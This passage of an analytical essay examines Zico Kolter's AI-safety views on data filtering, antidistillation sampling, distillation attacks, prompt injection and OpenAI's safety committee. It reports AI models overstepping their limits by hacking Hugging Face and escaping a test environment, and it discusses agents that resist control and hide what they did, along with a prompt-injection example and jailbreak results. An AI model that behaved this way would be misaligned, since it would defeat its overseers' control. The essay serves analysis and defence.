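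O'Brien and colleagues also tested two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one ordinary and one filtered. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but easier to jailbreak by showing it examples of harmful answers. They describe this model only as filtered, so the result may not apply to the full procedure with refusals and warning tokens.

They explain the difference by saying that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. A model can't work out the details of a laboratory protocol it has never read, and only a small share of documents contain them. Being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special information, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere. This explanation seems plausible and fits both sets of results, though the evidence comes from a few small models and one area of biology. If they're right,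 acting on Kolter's premise requires filtering to remove dangerous facts and something like the refusals and moral lessons to shape behaviour.

Filtering has limits even for facts. The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, as a search tool might. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle most with getting good data, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

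Work in 2026 mostly supports shaping models in pretraining:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Filtering worked better as models grew. For their largest models it was as if training on medicine had become 7,000 times less efficient.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model against medical knowledge during pretraining. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model, at a size of one billion parameters.
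- *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) comes closest to replicating Kolter's result. Its method teaches a model to reflect on whether a response is safe. Hostile fine-tuning quickly erased this habit when the model had learned it only after pretraining, but the habit lasted better when pretraining had included it too.

It is harder to say whether any of this happens in the largest models. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

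### What else the filter removes

The obvious objection is that dangerous knowledge is often useful. O'Brien and colleagues used a biology test that includes a question about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy would want to know the answer. A model that can't provide it is safer in one sense but worse at medicine, and most of the people who lose out would not have misused the information.

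Removing tokens instead of documents reduces this drawback but doesn't eliminate it. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material. The model's ability to use supplied passages is an advantage here. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in the version for approved researchers. Neither approach helps someone who needs the knowledge but can only get an open model.

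*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political version of the objection. A government could use the same filters to suppress whatever it dislikes, or even alter public data to influence models that other people train. This risk is a good reason for developers to disclose what they filter out, but it doesn't make filtering out weapons research wrong.

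### Text that teaches nothing

Distillation gets around all these precautions because another model can learn much of a teacher model's ability from the teacher's answers, without access to its weights. The most useful answers for this purpose include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues, including Kolter, looked for a way to generate reasoning traces that people can use but student models can't learn from (*Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025). Kolter (2025) explained the method in a short talk of the same name on 23 April, the day before the keynote.

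The teacher's owner doesn't know which student someone will train, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on some task, such as solving maths problems. For every token the teacher might write next, imagine training the proxy on that token for one small step, and let Δ be the resulting rise in ℓ. The teacher then picks a token with probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(token)/τ + λΔ(token) ).

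Here p_T is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ is the weight the owner gives to making the text less useful for training student models.

Computing Δ directly is hopeless. It would take a separate training step and a full evaluation of the proxy for each token in the vocabulary, every time the teacher writes a token. But for a small training step of size η, calculus gives

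Δ(token)/η ≈ ⟨∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇log p_P(token)⟩,

where θ_P stands for the proxy's parameters, p_P for its probabilities, and the brackets for an inner product. The first gradient, call it g, is the same for every token, so one can compute it once and store it. The second still seems to require a gradient for each token. However, the inner product is also the rate at which log p_P(token) changes as the proxy's parameters move in the direction g (a directional derivative). One can estimate that rate by moving them a tiny distance ε and taking the difference:

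Δ̂(token) = [log p(token; θ_P + εg) − log p(token; θ_P)] / ε.

One forward pass through a model gives its probabilities for every possible next token, so the calculation needs only two extra passes per token, one through the proxy and one through a copy whose weights are shifted slightly in the direction g. The proxy's loss rises fastest in that direction, so the copy is a slightly worse student. The method favours tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the proxy does.

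Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the teacher has to choose between two words, τ = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.4:

| | Word A | Word B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's probability | 80% | 20% |
| Proxy's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Altered proxy's probability | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Δ̂ | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Probability after adjustment | 60% | 40% |

For word A, Δ̂ is log(0.594/0.6)/0.01, or about −1.0, so training on it would help a student, while training on word B would do harm. The adjusted weights are 0.8 × e^−0.4 ≈ 0.54 for word A and 0.2 × e^0.6 ≈ 0.36 for word B, which become 60% and 40% when scaled to add up to one. Word A is still more likely, but the teacher's probability of writing word B has doubled from 20% to 40%.

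Savani and colleagues tried this with a distilled seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as teacher, a Qwen model as proxy and a Llama model as student. On GSM8K, when the teacher's accuracy was 80%, the student's fell from 62% to about 45%. When the teacher's accuracy was 70%, the student did no better than if it had not been trained on the teacher's outputs. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

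The traces read oddly. In one, the teacher's response to a problem about a painter's sales begins with repetitions of "fiber" and an offer of help with XML-RPC, a way for computers to send each other requests. The response then solves the problem correctly. When the owner raises λ, much of the text becomes gibberish.

Kolter acknowledged that the method in his own paper was "not a practical approach yet". He said that it reduced the teacher's accuracy more than anyone would accept, and that people could probably get around it by filtering the text afterwards. Later research has mostly supported his assessment.

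### Better defences and a worse problem

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that the method slows the teacher down and sometimes makes it switch languages mid-trace. They instead train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so no proxy has to run during generation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting finished traces can improve the teacher's accuracy while reducing students' accuracy to close to random guessing on one test. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, which makes the changes harder to spot.

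*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that defences can work under one threat model and fail under another, a problem that certified robustness also ran into. *The Distillation Game* (2026) recommends testing defences against student models that adapt, for instance by choosing which traces to learn from.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) give the most damaging example in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beats either one alone, so a serious competitor would presumably do both. When they did both to a small student, antidistillation sampling did it almost no harm, except at a strength that cut the teacher's own performance by 86%. Even the mildest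 setting they tried cut the teacher's performance by 10%. Their experiments cover only maths, and they tested reinforcement learning only on models of up to three billion parameters.

Commercial developers use a simpler defence and show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that a student model trained on these summaries, and then with reinforcement learning, does almost as well as one trained on the full traces. I think they are right that an explanation good enough to help a researcher will usually help a rival too.

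Distillation has become a source of dispute between governments as well as companies. In early 2025, American critics accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of training its R1 model on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek's researchers rebutted the charge, but according to Javaheri and colleagues, it resurfaced in 2026, when Google and Anthropic also reported further distillation attacks. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to the reports, attackers spread their requests over many accounts in different places, which makes them hard to catch in time.

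It's difficult to know how much the Chinese laboratories gained from distillation. Nobody outside them knows how they trained their models, and the companies accusing them sell the models that were allegedly distilled. The laboratories do seem to have used distillation, but that doesn't mean it explains most of their progress.

### Why prevent copying?

Kolter named two motives in his April talk. Companies don't want open models to be as good as the ones they sell. He also personally believes it is safer if closed models stay ahead for at least a while, so that people can learn what the new models can do before anyone can clone them. Savani and colleagues add that a distilled student model often lacks its teacher's resistance to jailbreaks.

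Both motives favor the same choice, and Kolter has an interest in that choice as a director of OpenAI, but this doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so delaying its release has some value if the developer uses the time to look for dangers.

But open models also have safety benefits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these models let researchers everywhere find and fix flaws, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Kolter's own group, for example, ran its antidistillation experiments entirely on models whose weights anyone can download. If closed models had a long lead, academics would be studying systems well behind the ones that matter most, which is close to the problem Kolter complained about in the keynote.

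What a developer needs to protect also depends on its motive. A company that wants to keep its customers has to protect everything its model does well, including grade-school maths, while a developer worried about safety mainly needs to protect a few dangerous abilities and can refuse requests that involve them. Javaheri and colleagues, who are pessimistic about most defences, think this one is sensible. They cite Anthropic's report that its restrictions on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills.

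## What Kolter says frontier models need

According to the note-taker, the part of the talk on AI safety ended with three questions. Are researchers fixing only superficial problems? Can they identify the underlying ones? And could better models solve these problems anyway? The notes also record a complaint that academics pay too little attention to foundational safety problems. They don't record answers to the three questions, so the answers below come from interviews in which Kolter has addressed all three.

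### Three stages of risk

In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that FAR.AI published in February 2025, Kolter described three stages of risk:

1. Other people manipulate a user's AI. Kolter said he couldn't let an AI handle his email, because a stranger could write to it, tell it to forget its instructions, and get it to send out a university acceptance letter.
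2. Users do harm with a capable AI. It might help them build a biological weapon or attack software through a flaw that its makers don't know about.
3. The AI itself does harm. Kolter meant loss of control, such as a system that keeps improving itself and that nobody can restrain. He did not mean an agent that sends someone the wrong file by mistake.

He expected the risks to develop in that order. But he didn't want researchers to spend a year fixing prompt injection before moving on, because the later stages could do much more damage.

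Kolter was most confident about the first stage, because nobody will buy an agent that occasionally uploads the company's finances to the public internet. On the second, he thought developers had become better at assessing the dangers than at deciding what to do about them. He was least certain about the third, which he had considered speculative a few years earlier. He said people still relied on "vibes" to judge how much a piece of research reduced the risk of catastrophe.

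He also said his own research was mostly about the first two stages. He thought it would help with the third, because a system that follows directions is easier to control, but he didn't think it would be enough. His view is close to a yes to the first question in the notes.

Kolter's three stages leave out harm from ordinary use. A chatbot can harm a vulnerable person without an attacker, a malicious user or a loss of control. The four categories he used in an undated Carnegie Mellon University podcast seem better because they include effects on jobs, the economy and mental health.

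### Would better models solve the problem?

Kolter said on the MAD Podcast in May 2026 that "you can't just sort of trust models to get safer by getting bigger," according to *Lessons from Zico Kolter*, a collection of his remarks. He narrowed the claim in a June podcast interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. He started to say that bigger models don't get safer, then corrected himself and said that they don't get more robust to attack. He said models were becoming more robust, but only because developers explicitly trained them for it.

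The narrower claim is easier to defend. A bigger model might make fewer accidental mistakes and still be just as easy to trick.

Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, supported the claim with a chart from the company's prompt-injection benchmark. The chart compares each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeed. Fredrikson saw essentially no correlation. Kolter saw a small one, but thought differences in safety training might be distorting the comparison. The chart is decent evidence, though a science score doesn't measure size, and the models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train one design at several sizes, with no safety training, and attack each version.

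Besides explicit training, Kolter recommends a separate filter. Gray Swan sells one called Cygnal, a small model that checks incoming material and the actions an agent is about to take against the customer's written rules. Fredrikson explained that a general-purpose model has to do a difficult job while keeping track of a list of rules, and that attackers succeed by confusing it about which rules apply.

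Kolter has an interest in saying that models need a product like this, but Anthropic's use of separate classifiers suggests that the advice is sound. He also doesn't promise too much for the product. He compared stopping prompt injection completely to writing software with no bugs, a good goal that people probably won't reach soon. This is much more modest than the strict enforcement described in his keynote abstract.

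Better models could still help indirectly. Gray Swan has trained a model called Shade to attack other models, because ordinary frontier models often refuse. Kolter said Shade was now better than people at attacking models, though Fredrikson limited that claim to particular tasks and a fixed amount of time.

Kolter has greater hopes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He pointed out that researchers still don't understand neural networks, even though they can observe every neuron, reset the network and run it again, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. He thinks the field has mainly lacked patience and labour, which coding agents can supply. When the host remarked that AI security would never be solved, Kolter replied, "We will solve it by fully understanding the models."

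That is the closest Kolter comes to naming the underlying problem. His answer is plausible, but understanding why a trick works on a model doesn't necessarily show how to prevent it.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

Shlegeris also asked Kolter whether AI companies would have adequate security in time. People at the conference had been calling for SL-5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. It is meant to stop even the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights. Shlegeris had heard that reaching it would take five years, while friends at AI companies expected superintelligence in three.

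Kolter thought companies could build sufficient security for the AI of the next three years, but only with a lot of work. For AI that could replace some human labour, he thought SL-3 might be enough, because theft would mainly hurt the developer's competitive position. He acknowledged that this depended on reducing many of the model's other dangers.

He then argued that securing the weights was "only a small piece of the puzzle". The argument goes like this:

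1. A developer has to let people use its model.
2. Those people can distil it, copying a large part of what it does for much less than training from scratch would cost.
3. They may then release the copy openly, perhaps a year later.

So a developer could reach SL-5 and much of its model's ability could still spread. The 2026 reports of large-scale distillation support the second step.

Kolter is right that securing the weights isn't enough, but calling it a "small piece" seems too strong. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model immediately and can fine-tune away its safeguards, while copying the model's answers takes longer and produces only a partial imitation.

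The argument also doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps to itself. Outsiders can't query such a model, so they can't distil it, and the security of the weights and surrounding computers matters much more. Kolter assumed that the most capable systems would be for sale.

### Models inside the company

Kolter defended this assumption in the same conversation. He said that systems running only inside companies might one day be society's biggest concern, but he didn't expect this "in the super near future". He was more worried about very capable systems that anyone could use or misuse.

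Shlegeris thought companies would keep loosening their controls because checking everything an agent does is so tedious. He had built an agent that needed him to press a key before it ran each command, and the obvious next step was to remove the key press. Kolter replied that this was still far from full autonomy. As far as he knew, OpenAI was not running any agent with access to its own weights.

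Seventeen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models. A day earlier, OpenAI had described another unreleased model that escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

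OpenAI attributed the attack to its own models, not to a malicious user or an outsider, so the attack doesn't fit Kolter's first two stages. It fell well short of the runaway system in his third stage, but it was much closer to that than to an agent sending the wrong file. It also happened while prompt injection was still unsolved, so the stages overlap more than his description suggested.

Kolter's forecast about internal systems looks poor in hindsight. Shlegeris was worried about the right thing, because Kolter had relied on limits to what agents were allowed to do, and these agents went beyond their limits. In Kolter's defense, one could say that "near future" is vague, or that public models still cause more harm in total. To his credit, he also said in the same conversation that he was very uncertain, and that his biggest worry was experts getting locked into a view of the world after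 it had changed.

### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September because of what might happen inside AI companies. The first main part of his case, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), is that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. Better models would then do better research, which would produce even better models. If this feedback is strong enough, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the transformer was invented.

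Second, developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power, resist control and hide what they have done, and Christiano thinks the recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, though he said these figures only expressed his subjective beliefs.

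By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The two estimates may not cover the same event, so the increase may not be meaningful. Christiano also said of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

Kolter agrees with some of this. In February 2025 he wanted researchers to look for technical or political ways to slow a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, if one came. But he also wants agents to automate the science of AI, starting with interpretability, and that is uncomfortably close to what Christiano fears. An agent that can design and run experiments on a network's internals can probably also help build a more capable network. Kolter could reply that interpretability should therefore come first. That seems right, but the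 order would matter only if a company held back the other research.

### The committee's powers and record

Matt O'Brien interviewed Kolter about the SSC for the Associated Press in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). The committee then had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command. Altman had left it in 2024. Kolter said its concerns included leaked data, the security of model weights, bioweapons and users' mental health. OpenAI was then facing a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long interactions with ChatGPT.

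Kolter said the committee could ask OpenAI to delay releasing a model until the company had taken certain precautions. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever had to stop or change a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

A week before the interview appeared, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed to let OpenAI adopt a new business structure that makes it easier to raise money. In return, OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the new company's, though he could attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its board received about safety decisions.

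Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They still strengthen its position, because OpenAI has now made commitments to two state governments and would find it harder to quietly abandon them. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. But he said nobody knew yet whether the commitments would have any effect in practice.

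Calvin's point about staff matters because a handful of directors can't test a frontier model themselves. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July that assessed catastrophic risks, known as its preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee had the final say on releases when Christiano joined it. If so, the committee must at least have allowed OpenAI to release its Astra model in early September, only weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI didn't answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought.

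Very little about the committee's work is public. It carried out a 90-day review in 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the review and the decision to make the group an independent board committee under Kolter. No later announcement seems to credit the committee with a particular decision.

The closest candidate came in late September 2026, when OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on the delay, approved it or had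 nothing to do with it. The delay was encouraging either way, but it provides little evidence of how well the committee works.

A veto over releases would also have come too late for Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still evaluating the models, and Christiano's worst case could happen without any release. OpenAI says the committee oversees development as well as release, but the power Kolter described to the Associated Press was over releases.

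### Two jobs

Kolter also advises Gray Swan, and he told Shlegeris that AI companies were the market for its testing tools. By June 2026 the company had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos for prompt injection and was helping other frontier developers test their safeguards. Kolter, who oversees safety at OpenAI, therefore has a stake in a company that works for one of OpenAI's main rivals.

No prominent critic seems to have publicly objected to this, but if OpenAI also pays Gray Swan, Kolter might hesitate to delay a good customer's model. He might also favour more outside testing than is necessary, since that is what Gray Swan sells. These opposite biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out. He may also learn about one developer's weaknesses while working for another.

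In his defence, ICLR listed both roles in its introduction to the keynote, so he isn't hiding them. He also said that the big developers will want to build their own defences, which limits what Gray Swan can sell them. And it would be hard to find someone who knows how to break LLMs but has no ties to the companies that make them.

Still, neither Kolter nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether he recuses himself when the committee considers work by Gray Swan or its competitors. They could settle most of the matter by disclosing any payments and adopting a rule that he recuse himself in those cases.
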